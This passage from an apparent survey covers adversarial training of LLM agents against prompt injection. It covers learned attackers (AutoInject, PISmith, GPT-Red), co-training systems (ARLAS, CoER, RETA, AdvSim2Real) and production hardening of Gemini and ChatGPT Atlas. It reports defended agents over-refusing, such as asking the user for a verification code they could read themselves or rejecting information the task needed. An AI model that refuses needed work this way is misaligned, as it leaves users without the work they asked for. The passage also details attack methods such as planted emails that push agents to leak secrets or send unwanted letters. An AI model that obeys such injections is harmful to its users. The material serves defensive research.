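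Only these task skeletons are fixed. During training, an attacker model with no safety guardrails fills the slot. It writes a message, tests it on the current version of the defender and uses the grade to revise it, up to a set number of tries. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages become harder to resist as the defender improves. IH-Challenge therefore falls between training on a fixed set of attacks and training both models together.

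Training GPT-5 Mini this way raised its average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

OpenAI also ran a harder test with human attackers, paying 127 remote workers to attack the models and revise their attempts, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The tasks were of IH-Challenge's own types, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would misuse a tool.

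Science and mathematics scores held steady, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The dataset also includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these requests out, measured robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

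### RAISED

Agents trained against injections can over-refuse by declining to act on tool output that a task requires. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to change a password on a service that emails a verification code. The undefended model read the code and finished the task. A model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code, even though it had been told to complete the task alone and had a tool to read the email. The researchers suspect that training had repeatedly penalised the model for acting on tool output and seldom rewarded it for doing so. Their examples don't establish how often this happens.

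RAISED, published in October 2026, tries to preserve the model's old behaviour by using it as the training target. A frozen, undefended copy of the model generates small tasks with working tools, solves them, and keeps those where a program confirms success. In many tasks, the agent must act on something a tool returns, such as a corrected file name or a required next step.

The same frozen copy writes the attacks in separate calls, as injections for selected tool outputs. Each call includes the tool output, the attacker's goal and the available tools, but not the user's request or the full solution. The injections are stored before training begins, and the copy gets no feedback from the model being trained to resist them.

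The trainable model then reads each solved task, half the time with injections added, and learns to predict each next token as the frozen copy did when it read the clean version. This is self-distillation, since the teacher is the model's own earlier self. The loss is the sum, over the tokens the model wrote, of

D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for token i on the clean text, pᵢ is the trainable model's set on the text it was shown, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets are identical. Unlike the preference loss, this one rises whenever the right answer loses probability.

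Dhouib and colleagues trained three open models on 10,000 tasks each. The table gives results for Gemma 4 12B on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which outside text often contains instructions the agent should follow. "Finished" is the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack, and "attacked" is the share of test cases in which a fixed attack succeeded.

| Training | AgentDojo finished | AgentDojo attacked | AgentDyn finished | AgentDyn attacked |
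|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Meta SecAlign recipe | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| Preference loss on RAISED's tasks | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The training tasks seem to matter more than the new loss, because most of the improvement over Meta SecAlign already appears in the third row, before the loss changes. When the researchers stopped steering the generator towards tasks with useful tool instructions, the share of finished AgentDojo tasks fell back to 80.8%. RAISED slightly reduced ordinary ability. The score of Nemotron 3 Nano, another of the three models, fell from 46.2% to 42.7% on one test of tool use in conversation.

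The comparison also depends on when training stops. Doubling the number of training steps with the Meta SecAlign recipe cut successful attacks on Nemotron from 4.0% to 0.7% of AgentDojo cases, but it also lowered the model's score on short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%.

### Attackers that learn

All of RAISED's results, and most of Meta SecAlign's, come from tests with fixed attacks. An evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues had already succeeded against Meta SecAlign 70B in 96% of scenarios. Two papers from 2026 instead use a small language model trained to write injections.

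Such an attacker is hard to train against a good defence. In the usual method, the attacker writes a group of injections, each earning a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. An injection's weight in the next update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight injections succeeds, its weight is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

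*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) addresses this with a system called AutoInject. A second model compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so even failed injections can earn different rewards. The attacker model has 1.5 billion parameters and can make up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker goal. It also earns a reward when the agent finishes the user's task, which makes the attack harder to notice.

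AutoInject succeeded against Meta SecAlign 70B in 21.88% of cases on a selection of the hardest AgentDojo tasks. Five of the six standard attack templates never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded in 3.12% of cases. These percentages match 7 successes and 1 success in 32 cases, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the model clearly has a weakness that the templates did not expose.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on the 8B version of Meta SecAlign. Their attacker receives only the 0 or 1. When successes are rare, its training pushes it to keep its wording varied and gives each success up to five times the normal weight. They trained the attacker on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not seen.

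Fixed attacks succeeded in 4% to 7% of attempts on average. PISmith succeeded in 87%, and within ten attempts it succeeded in nearly every case. An attacker trained by the same basic method without the two changes succeeded in only 5%. Anyone who had tested the model with only that attacker would have wrongly concluded that it withstood adaptive attacks.

Most of these benchmarks consist of questions about documents and involve no tools. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent makes a single harmful tool call, PISmith succeeded against the same model in 99% of attempts. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained with the instruction hierarchy, was no more resistant. On the longer tasks of AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 62% of attempts, compared with 23% for the best template. The 87% and AutoInject's 21.88% cannot be compared directly because the models, tasks and query budgets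 differ.

Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith on their own models. In most configurations the attacker never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They do not treat the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness, and the 5% result above supports their caution.

### What fixed examples teach

Training rewards any rule that separates the injected instructions in the examples from everything else. The developer wants the model to use the role label, but position, tone or irrelevance to the task may separate the examples just as well. If so, a fixed set has no examples that would correct a model for relying on them. The clearest documented case is that models trained with SecAlign learned to ignore the last instruction, which was discovered only because it also broke legitimate tasks.

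Varying the position removes that shortcut but leaves others. In Meta SecAlign's data, every injected instruction is an ordinary request drawn at random, so it is rarely related to the user's task, and nine in ten are undisguised. A model could learn to ignore unrelated requests without using the label. Nobody has shown directly which rule these models use. But an attacker that learns from its failures does not need to know the rule, only to find wording that the rule doesn't cover. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr make this point when they describe learned attacks as outside the distribution of any fixed training set.

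The models learn more than a list of forbidden phrases. Meta SecAlign 70B was trained with injections only at the beginning or end of the data, but when Chen and colleagues blended several into the middle of news articles, the training still cut the attack success rate from 52.9% to zero. Asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training. GCG, an attack with full access to the model's weights, succeeded on 47.1% of prompts, down from 98.1%.

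The training also adds no computation when the agent runs, and it stops people who copy a known attack and try it once. It hinders a determined attacker less than the fixed tests suggest. Meta SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can practise on them unobserved. PISmith learned from 100 examples and also worked on unfamiliar tasks, so the attacker need not repeat the practice for each victim.

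Revising the attacks during training should close some of these gaps, but an attacker model with fixed weights can only use the strategies it already has. When Guo and colleagues froze their improved GPT-5 Mini and trained an attacker against it, the attack success rate started low and climbed steadily. They left open what would happen if both models trained at the same time.

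## Training the attacker and the defender together

Co-training updates the weights of both the attacker and the defender. The attacker trains against each new version of the defender, then writes the injections that the defender trains on next. This is self-play, the method computer programs used to reach superhuman strength at Go. Unlike a Go program, which only has to beat its opponent, the defender also has to complete the user's task.

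### One round of training

The published systems differ in detail, but a round of co-training has roughly six steps. For the bookkeeper's assistant, they would be:

1. The training program chooses a user task (summarise the morning's email), a starting state for the tools and a goal for the attacker (get an invoice sent to an outside address). Some rounds have no attacker, so that the defender also practises ordinary work.
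2. The attacker model reads its goal and part of what has happened so far, then writes an injection. The program inserts it somewhere an outsider could write, such as the body of one email. The attacker cannot touch the system message or the bookkeeper's request.
3. The defender works through the task with real tool calls in a simulated office. In some systems the attacker gets another turn each time the agent opens something else an outsider could have written.
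4. Two separate checks establish whether the invoice left and whether the summary is finished. Both can be true of the same run.
5. Each model receives a reward that depends on the two answers.
6. The training algorithm makes the words each model wrote more likely if the run went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse. Words that came from a tool or from the other model count only as context.

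The models learn nothing from the last two steps when every run ends the same way, and an untrained attacker may almost never succeed. Developers therefore usually start by training the models to imitate larger models' successful runs. The defender can also be separate from the agent. A system called WARD, for example, trains a guard classifier against its attacker.

### RETA and ARLAS

RETA uses a simpler design without this loop, although it appeared eight months after ARLAS, the first of the co-trained systems below. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen, undefended model, and store every injection that works. They then train the defender on the stored injections, so the attacker never trains against the defender.

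In a pilot, the attacker earned rewards only for success. It settled on two templates and kept producing variations of them. A defender trained on these attacks resisted the two templates but became slightly worse against an unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA therefore pays the attacker a bonus for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each new injection, because a comparison of the wording alone would count every paraphrase as new. The program keeps a dictionary of earlier strategies, broken down into reusable parts, and refreshes it every 50 training steps. A judge model then scores from 1 to 5 how completely the dictionary explains the new strategy, and the bonus is

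1 − (score − 1) / 4.

A fully familiar strategy earns nothing and a wholly new one earns 1.

The defender also has to write a short justification before each tool call. It must point out any text in the latest tool output meant to redirect it, and show that the next call follows from the user's request alone, which the attacker cannot change however often it rewords the email.

He and colleagues tested the parts on a 4-billion-parameter model, using an evolutionary search and 40 AgentDojo cases. The search succeeded in 20 cases when the defender had trained only on fixed attacks, 7 when it had trained on the attacker's archive, and 3 when the justifications and full set of rewards were added. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.9%, compared with 12.5% for Meta SecAlign and 32.1% with no defence.

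This reduced how often RETA's agent finished its task. Under adaptive attack it completed the user's task in 55.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the eight defences tested and well below Meta SecAlign's 69.2%. In some of the runs that He and colleagues inspected, the model rejected information the task required. In others it wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. Training rewarded the quality of the reasoning and the outcome of the run, but did not check that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

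ARLAS trains the attacker and the defender together. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a web agent invented personal details, such as a password, and let the attacker add a line to the page at every step. The attacker won if any of those details appeared in a tool call.

If the newest attacker and the newest defender train only against each other, they can cycle through the same attacks. The defender learns to resist one attack, so the attacker switches to another. As the defender learns to resist the second, it loses its resistance to the first, which the attacker can then use again. To avoid this, ARLAS keeps every earlier version of the attacker and draws one at random for each of the defender's training runs. The attacker trains only against the newest defender, since beating an outdated one would teach it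 little.

On Gemma 3 12B, the final attacker extracted personal details from the original model in 55% of episodes, compared with 41% for a defender trained without the store of past attackers and 34% for one trained with it. On Qwen3 14B, the training did not help against the strongest attacker, which succeeded in 12% of episodes against the original model and 17% against the trained one. On AgentDojo, which neither model had trained on, attack success fell by less than one percentage point for both.

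### The game in CoER

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026), short for co-evolution and refinement, keeps past opponents for both the attacker and the defender and adds a final stage in which the defender imitates stronger models. Attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5 9B, and the tasks come from seven simulated settings, four in AgentDojo and three in AgentDyn.

They model each run as a Markov game, in which players act in turn and the next state depends only on the current state and the action just taken. The state includes the contents of the tools, both players' histories, the places already used for injections, whose turn it is and how many turns remain. Neither player sees all of it. The attacker sees its goal, the text around its injection, its own earlier attempts and the defender's public messages and tool calls, but not the defender's private reasoning or system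 message.

The attacker can therefore revise its approach within a single run. In one shopping task, the defender ignored the first injection and decided to search more broadly, and the attacker then wrote an injection that presented the search results as incomplete. In a test against the original model with up to three injections per run, this kind of feedback raised the attack success rate from 29.6% to 38.8%.

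The rewards come at the end of the run:

| How the run ends | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished, attack failed | 1 | 0.05 |
| Task not finished, attack failed | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Attack succeeded, whether or not the task was finished | −1 | 1 |

The attacker gets its 0.05 only if all its output was in the required format. The two rewards in each row add up to 1.05, −0.15 and 0, so the game is general-sum; in a zero-sum game, every row would add up to zero. With these rewards, the attacker gains nothing by merely making the agent give up, and has to keep working towards its actual goal.

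### When trying beats stopping

The defender's three rewards determine how much risk it should accept. Suppose it has read something suspicious and can either stop, for a certain −0.2, or continue. Suppose also that continuing can end in only two ways, safe completion with probability *p* or compromise with probability 1 − *p*. The expected reward for continuing is

1 × *p* + (−1) × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

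Trying is worth more than −0.2 on average, and is therefore the defender's better choice, whenever its chance of staying safe, *p*, is above 40%. At 45%, for example, trying is worth −0.1 on average, even though the defender is more likely to be compromised than to stay safe.

If continuing can also end in a harmless failure, let *s* be the probability of safe completion and *a* the probability of compromise. The expected reward for continuing is then 1.2*s* − 0.8*a* − 0.2, and continuing is better whenever *s* is more than two-thirds of *a*.

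A threshold of 40% suits training, where too heavy a penalty could teach the defender to refuse everything before it has learned to do the work, but few banks would choose it for payments. With the other two rewards unchanged, a threshold of 95% would require a penalty of 23 for compromise. ARLAS has no threshold. Its defender loses 1 point for leaking a password and 1 point for failing the task, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Both players lose a point when the task fails, so ARLAS is not strictly the zero-sum game its designers call it.

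*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) deducts 8 points for a step in which the attack succeeds and awards 2 for one in which the agent refuses it, with a separate score for progress on the task. The algorithm rescales each score within a group of attempts before adding them together. As a result, when every step in a group is either a refusal or a successful attack, any other penalty would produce the same update.

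### Past opponents and demonstrations

CoER pairs the current attacker with the current defender in 40% of its attacked training runs. In 25% it pairs the current defender with a past attacker, and in another 25% the current attacker with a past defender. The remaining 10% use fixed templates. Only the current models are updated. Past attackers keep old tricks in the defender's training, while past defenders give the attacker a wider range of behaviour to exploit.

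Zhang and colleagues compared each version of the defender on 1,187 cases, using one attacker from the co-training run. The attacker's weights were fixed, but it could still adapt within a run. The figures are averages over three evaluations.

| Defender | Attack success, share of cases | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
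| Co-training, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

With co-training alone, the attacker still succeeded in a quarter of cases, only about five percentage points fewer than with training on fixed templates. Adding the demonstrations stopped nearly all of the remaining attacks. Keeping past opponents in training helped modestly. In a separate comparison with one evaluation per version, keeping both past attackers and past defenders raised the number of safe completions from 614 to 642, while keeping only past attackers, as ARLAS does, raised it to 619.

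The researchers collected the demonstrations by running their stored attackers against two much stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept runs in which code confirmed that the task was complete and the attack had failed, and discarded those with tool errors, repeated calls or too many turns. This left 5,760 runs, including 853 in which no injection had appeared. The defender then learned to predict every word the stronger model had written. A demonstration gives the defender a whole sequence of actions that works, whereas a reward of −1 only signals that something in a long run was wrong.

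Another experiment separates the effect of co-training from that of imitation. All four defenders below imitated the same two stronger models, using the same number of demonstrations.

| Starting model | Attacks during the demonstrations | Attack success | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed templates | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Original | Co-trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed templates | 9.0% | 65.0% |
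| Co-trained | Co-trained attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% |

The defender in the first row had no co-training, and its demonstrations came from fixed attacks. Even so, its attack success rate was 15.0%, well below the 25.8% measured after co-training alone on the same cases. On this test, co-training helped more as preparation for imitation than as a defence by itself. It supplied a better starting model and harder attacks, and both were necessary for the best result.

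Imitation also depends on having a good model to imitate. The same attacker succeeded against GLM-5.2, which had no CoER training, in only 0.4% of cases. Much of the last stage may therefore be transferring resistance that a stronger model already had, and the developer of the strongest model would have no stronger model to imitate.

The 0.2% figure was also measured against one particular attacker, which started from the same 9B model as the defender, and the demonstrations came from attackers produced in the same training run. When four of these attackers had two attempts each, they together succeeded in 5.0% of cases. The researchers also froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it, but the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6%. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because an attacker that starts with a success rate of 0.4% seldom receives a reward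 to learn from.

The result was quite different on AgentLAB, a benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the attacks. Attack success was 37.4% against the original model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the demonstrations. Co-training accounted for most of the reduction, while the demonstrations mainly helped the agent finish tasks, raising safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%. The 14.1% rate is a better guide than 0.2% to how often an attacker from outside the training run would succeed.

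Without attacks, the finished defender completed 80.5% of tasks across the seven settings, slightly more than the original's 77.9%. In a separate run of AgentDojo's standard test, however, its completion rate without attacks fell from 93.8% to 86.6%, and it completed 11 of the 16 banking tasks, down from 15.

### AdvSim2Real

CoER needs a working set of tools for every training task. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the website with a world model, a language model that predicts the next page from the current page and the agent's action. A new training task then needs only a goal and a first page, and another model can write both. The agent has 4 billion parameters, and a larger model judges whether it has finished each task.

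The first stage has no attacker. A curriculum model writes tasks and the agent attempts each one several times. If it solves a share *p* of the attempts, the curriculum model earns

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for tasks that resemble one another. With six attempts, a task solved three times earns 1, one solved five times earns a third, and one solved every time or never earns nothing. Tasks of middling difficulty teach the most, because the agent can learn only from a mixture of successes and failures.

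The attacker joins in the second stage. It writes one injection per run and chooses when to insert it. The attacker is rewarded for "success flips", which count only failures that the injection seems to have caused. To measure them, the program first saves several runs without an attack. It then replays each successful run up to the chosen moment, adds the injection and lets the agent continue. If four of six clean runs succeeded and three of those four now fail, the attacker's reward is ¾. Rewarding every failure would be simpler, but it would also credit the attacker for tasks that the agent could not do anyway.

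Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, and a dash means they did not run the test.

| Test | Original model | After the curriculum | After attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated web, no attack | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Simulated web, attackers from training | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Simulated web, Kimi K3 as attacker | 23.0% | – | 30.7% |
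| Real browser, no attack | 25.6% | 44.4% | – |

Kimi K3, a frontier model that took no part in the training, did far more damage than the trained attackers. This was partly because it chose to inject in at least 95% of runs, while they did so in 67% to 81%. Completion rose from 23.0% to 30.7%, but it had already reached 29.7% after the first of three rounds of attack training. Without a test of the agent right after the curriculum, we cannot tell how much of the rise came from training on attacks and how much from getting better at filling in forms.

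The browser result shows that skills learned on imaginary pages carry over to a real browser, where code checks the submitted form. The attack-trained agent was never run there, so it is unknown whether resistance to injection also carries over.

The attacker in AdvSim2Real only has to prevent the task from being completed, so none of these figures measures whether it reached a goal of its own. If it adds a notice that submission is blocked and the agent reports this to the user, the run counts as a failure even though the agent did nothing harmful. In 13.4% of the runs that an injection turned from success to failure, the agent took exactly the same actions as it had without the injection and changed only its final message. Hashmi and colleagues also did not check that each task was still possible after the injection. A completion rate of 30.7% therefore doesn't mean that the attacker controlled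 the agent in the other 69.3% of runs, and it can't be compared with CoER's attack success rates.

### Collapse, forgetting and wrong verdicts

An attacker rewarded for succeeding tends to repeat what works. This happened in RETA's pilot, and Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where they trained attackers and defenders for chat safety using GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against others in its group.

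RETA's bonus for new strategies is the most direct remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. He et al. trained fresh defenders on attacks from successive phases of two runs, then tested them on a kind of attack absent from training. That attack's success rate fell from 50% to 20% over the phases of the run with the bonus and rose from 20% to 25% over those of the run without it. These trends favor the bonus, but the runs started 30 points apart and finished only five points apart.

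To keep attacks varied, AdvSim2Real penalises injections with similar wording, but a paraphrase can evade this penalty. ARLAS relies instead on its store of past attackers. Wang and colleagues show that their attacks became less alike during training, as measured by a numerical sentence-similarity score, but He and colleagues object that two sentences can score as dissimilar and still use the same trick. CoER starts from varied examples and exposes the attacker to past defenders, but does not measure how many distinct strategies result.

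Instead of training an attacker, CoDeL has a language model propose injections and uses a tree search to choose which to pursue. The search branches first on when to inject, then on the method and finally on the wording. It favours branches that succeed often and take effect late, and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Yang and colleagues look for delayed attacks because existing defences handle them badly. When they rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks to look like part of the normal workflow, with the same goals, the success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 6% to 21%. In their tests, training on the attacks the search found cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2%.

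ARLAS and CoER store old models to prevent forgetting, while AdvSim2Real stores old attacks. The planned mixture for AdvSim2Real's second stage is half new attacks, a quarter old attacks and a quarter tasks with no attack. Storing text takes fewer resources, but a stored model can write a new injection for each new task. RETA's defender trains on a single archive throughout, so it has no earlier rounds to forget, but it also never trains on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

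Wrong verdicts do more harm in training than in testing, because both models learn from them. The judge in AdvSim2Real accepted two runs that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the right answer was 21,042. In the real browser, it accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the runs that failed the code-based check. The simulated web was even more lenient. After the curriculum stage, 36% of runs succeeded there but failed in the browser on the same task. Hashmi and colleagues kept the world model and judge unchanged throughout, which makes versions of the agent comparable but doesn't correct the errors.

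CoER uses code to check both outcomes, has a confirmed safe solution for every task, and discards a run if the checker itself breaks down. ARLAS searches tool calls for the exact personal details. This test takes little compute and is consistent, but it would miss a password the agent had encoded first. RETA also checks outcomes with code, and uses judge models only to score the defender's written reasoning and the variety of the attacker's strategies. Both scores count for less than the outcomes.

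### What 4B and 9B models can show

Controlled comparisons are easier to run on small models. Even at 9 billion parameters, CoER's co-training stage used 56 GPUs, and few academic groups could repeat it at ten times the size to see what each part contributes. The comparison of starting models and demonstrations is good evidence that both mattered for this model. The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker, because CoER's three evaluations all used the same trained defender and so do not show how much results would vary between training runs. The gain of about two points from past opponents could be within that variation.

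These success rates are weak evidence about stronger models, which start from different rates. CoER's attacker succeeded in 41.3% of cases against the original 9B model but in only 0.8% against GPT-5.4. A developer of such a model would need a much stronger attacker to find enough failures for co-training to correct. After all its training, AdvSim2Real's 4B agent completed 57.5% of tasks under attack, while the ordinary 9B model from the same family completed 57.0%. On that measure, the training helped about as much as moving up one model size. Only a few companies can run the experiments needed to find out whether self-play still helps at the largest scale, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

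## Adversarial training of production models

Companies that sell models must defend them without making them worse at other tasks, and must renew the defence for every release. Academic work on co-training can ignore both requirements. According to their published accounts, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both build automated attackers, find injections that work on their current models, and train later models to resist them.

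### Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's work on defending Gemini 2.5. In the tests, an attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation to make the agent send out a secret from the user's conversation, such as a passport number, through one of its tools. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the conversation, so a single text has to work on many users. The researchers created 2,000 conversations for each scenario, tuned the attacks on some of them and measured success on others. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made a correct tool call containing the real secret.

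They searched for such texts in three ways. In Actor-Critic, one model writes an injection, the target returns the probability that it would make the harmful call, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam Search starts from a plain request, appends random tokens and keeps those that raise that probability. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needs only the target's replies. It scores each reply by the number of edits needed to turn it into the tool call the attacker wants. In every scenario, at least one method found a text that worked on more than 70% of unseen conversations against Gemini 2.0 with no defence. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

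To get enough attacks for training, the team had a model rewrite the successful ones for new situations, which produced thousands. To get a good reply to each, they ran Gemini again with a warning against revealing private information added at the end of the prompt. A separate model, given only the user's request and the reply, filtered out replies with actions that did not follow from the request. The team then fine-tuned Gemini to give the remaining replies to the same injections. As with Meta SecAlign, the target replies came from the model itself, to keep its ordinary behaviour from drifting. The team also used reinforcement learning.

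The table shows the share of unseen conversations in which each method's best text succeeded. The email tool appeared in the training data and the calendar tool did not.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six cells fell from 89% to 42%. Training stopped almost all the attacks made of random tokens, but TAP, which uses ordinary language, still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow injected ones better.

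Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run only a fixed test. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. However, adaptive attacks are not always stronger. When the team tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 with the three attack methods, injections optimised against the undefended model did better than adaptive ones in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences give the attack's search a poor signal without making the model safe, so a careful tester has to run both fixed and adaptive attacks.

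The warning also helped outside training. Adding it to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning was 10.8%, so the warning accounted for most of the protection in this scenario. But it tells the agent never to expose private information, even though users sometimes want it to, such as when an airline needs their passport number.

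### The Atlas update

Google released its fix as part of a new model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a shorter cycle, in which the company retrained an agent already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that views pages, clicks and types as the user would.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. While still reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so it expects its own attacker to have an advantage over real ones.

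In one attack found this way, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on it and sent the resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

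When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. They can also feed in techniques seen in real attacks. By the time OpenAI published its account on 22 December 2025, an agent retrained in one such cycle was already running for all Atlas users.

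OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop but does not report how long it took to get from discovery to release, or the attack success rate before or after the update. The account is still good evidence that a company can retrain and replace a deployed agent in response to its own attacks.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI extended this approach in GPT-Red, an attacker model it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. The attacker and a set of defenders train together, as in academic co-training, but on a much wider range of tasks.

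OpenAI gets that range by converting ordinary tasks into attack environments. It already had large collections of tasks for training its models to browse the web, read email and calendars, call developers' tools and write code. The training program interrupts the defender when it is about to read something an outsider could have written, the attacker edits that content, and the defender carries on. Adversarial training can therefore reuse much of what OpenAI already builds to make its models more capable.

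The attacker may change only a single tool response or a small set of files without special privileges. For example, it could replace one search result or the body of one email, but not the file that holds a user's standing instructions for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it is about to edit. It also gets a goal, such as stealing simulated private data or making the defender delete a directory.

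Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can use a tool to test drafts on the defender. Only the submitted attack counts towards the reward. GPT-Red saves a draft in a file and passes the file's location to the tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen point, runs the defender and returns the result, often with comments from judge models and the probability the defender gave each token. GPT-Red can then edit a few words and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. In one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

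The researchers tested the query tool separately, using an attacker they did not train. With the same number of queries, an attacker that could learn from each result succeeded more often than one making independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

An attacker with this much freedom could learn to cheat, for instance by changing how a search tool works instead of what a web page contains. Ordinary code and language models therefore check each final attack, and an invalid one receives no reward. Some tasks require the attack to match the format of the tool's output or stay within a length limit. When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task.

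In early runs with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of strategies, a familiar problem. Wallace and colleagues then trained the attacker against many defenders at once, including models that were each strong against different attacks, so that no single trick would work on all of them. Attacks found against one of nine frozen defenders did not always work on the other eight, because the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses.

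### What self-play contributed

Guo and colleagues left open what would happen if the attacker and defender trained at the same time on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's set of conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions. Wallace and colleagues ran that experiment with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. They compared an attacker that kept learning with two frozen attackers, only one of which could query the defender. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and finished with the best resistance to direct injections it had not trained on.

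The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist an approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker does not seem to have forgotten old attacks as it learned new ones. The researchers also report, without giving figures, that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on.

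This supports self-play for direct injections on a smaller model. Wallace and colleagues show no matching comparison at GPT-Red's full scale, and GPT-5.6, the model they set out to protect, was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play training. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's blog post announcing the attacker, the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. In this respect, GPT-5.6 is closer to RETA, whose defender trains on a stored archive of attacks, than to CoER.

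Across releases, however, OpenAI alternates between training the attacker and training the defender. It trained a series of weaker attackers before GPT-Red and used them on each new model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. It plans to train the next attacker against its newer, more resistant models. Because the attacker is a separate model, OpenAI also never trains the attacker's malicious skills into a model it sells.

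### Tests of the attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the agent under attack. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

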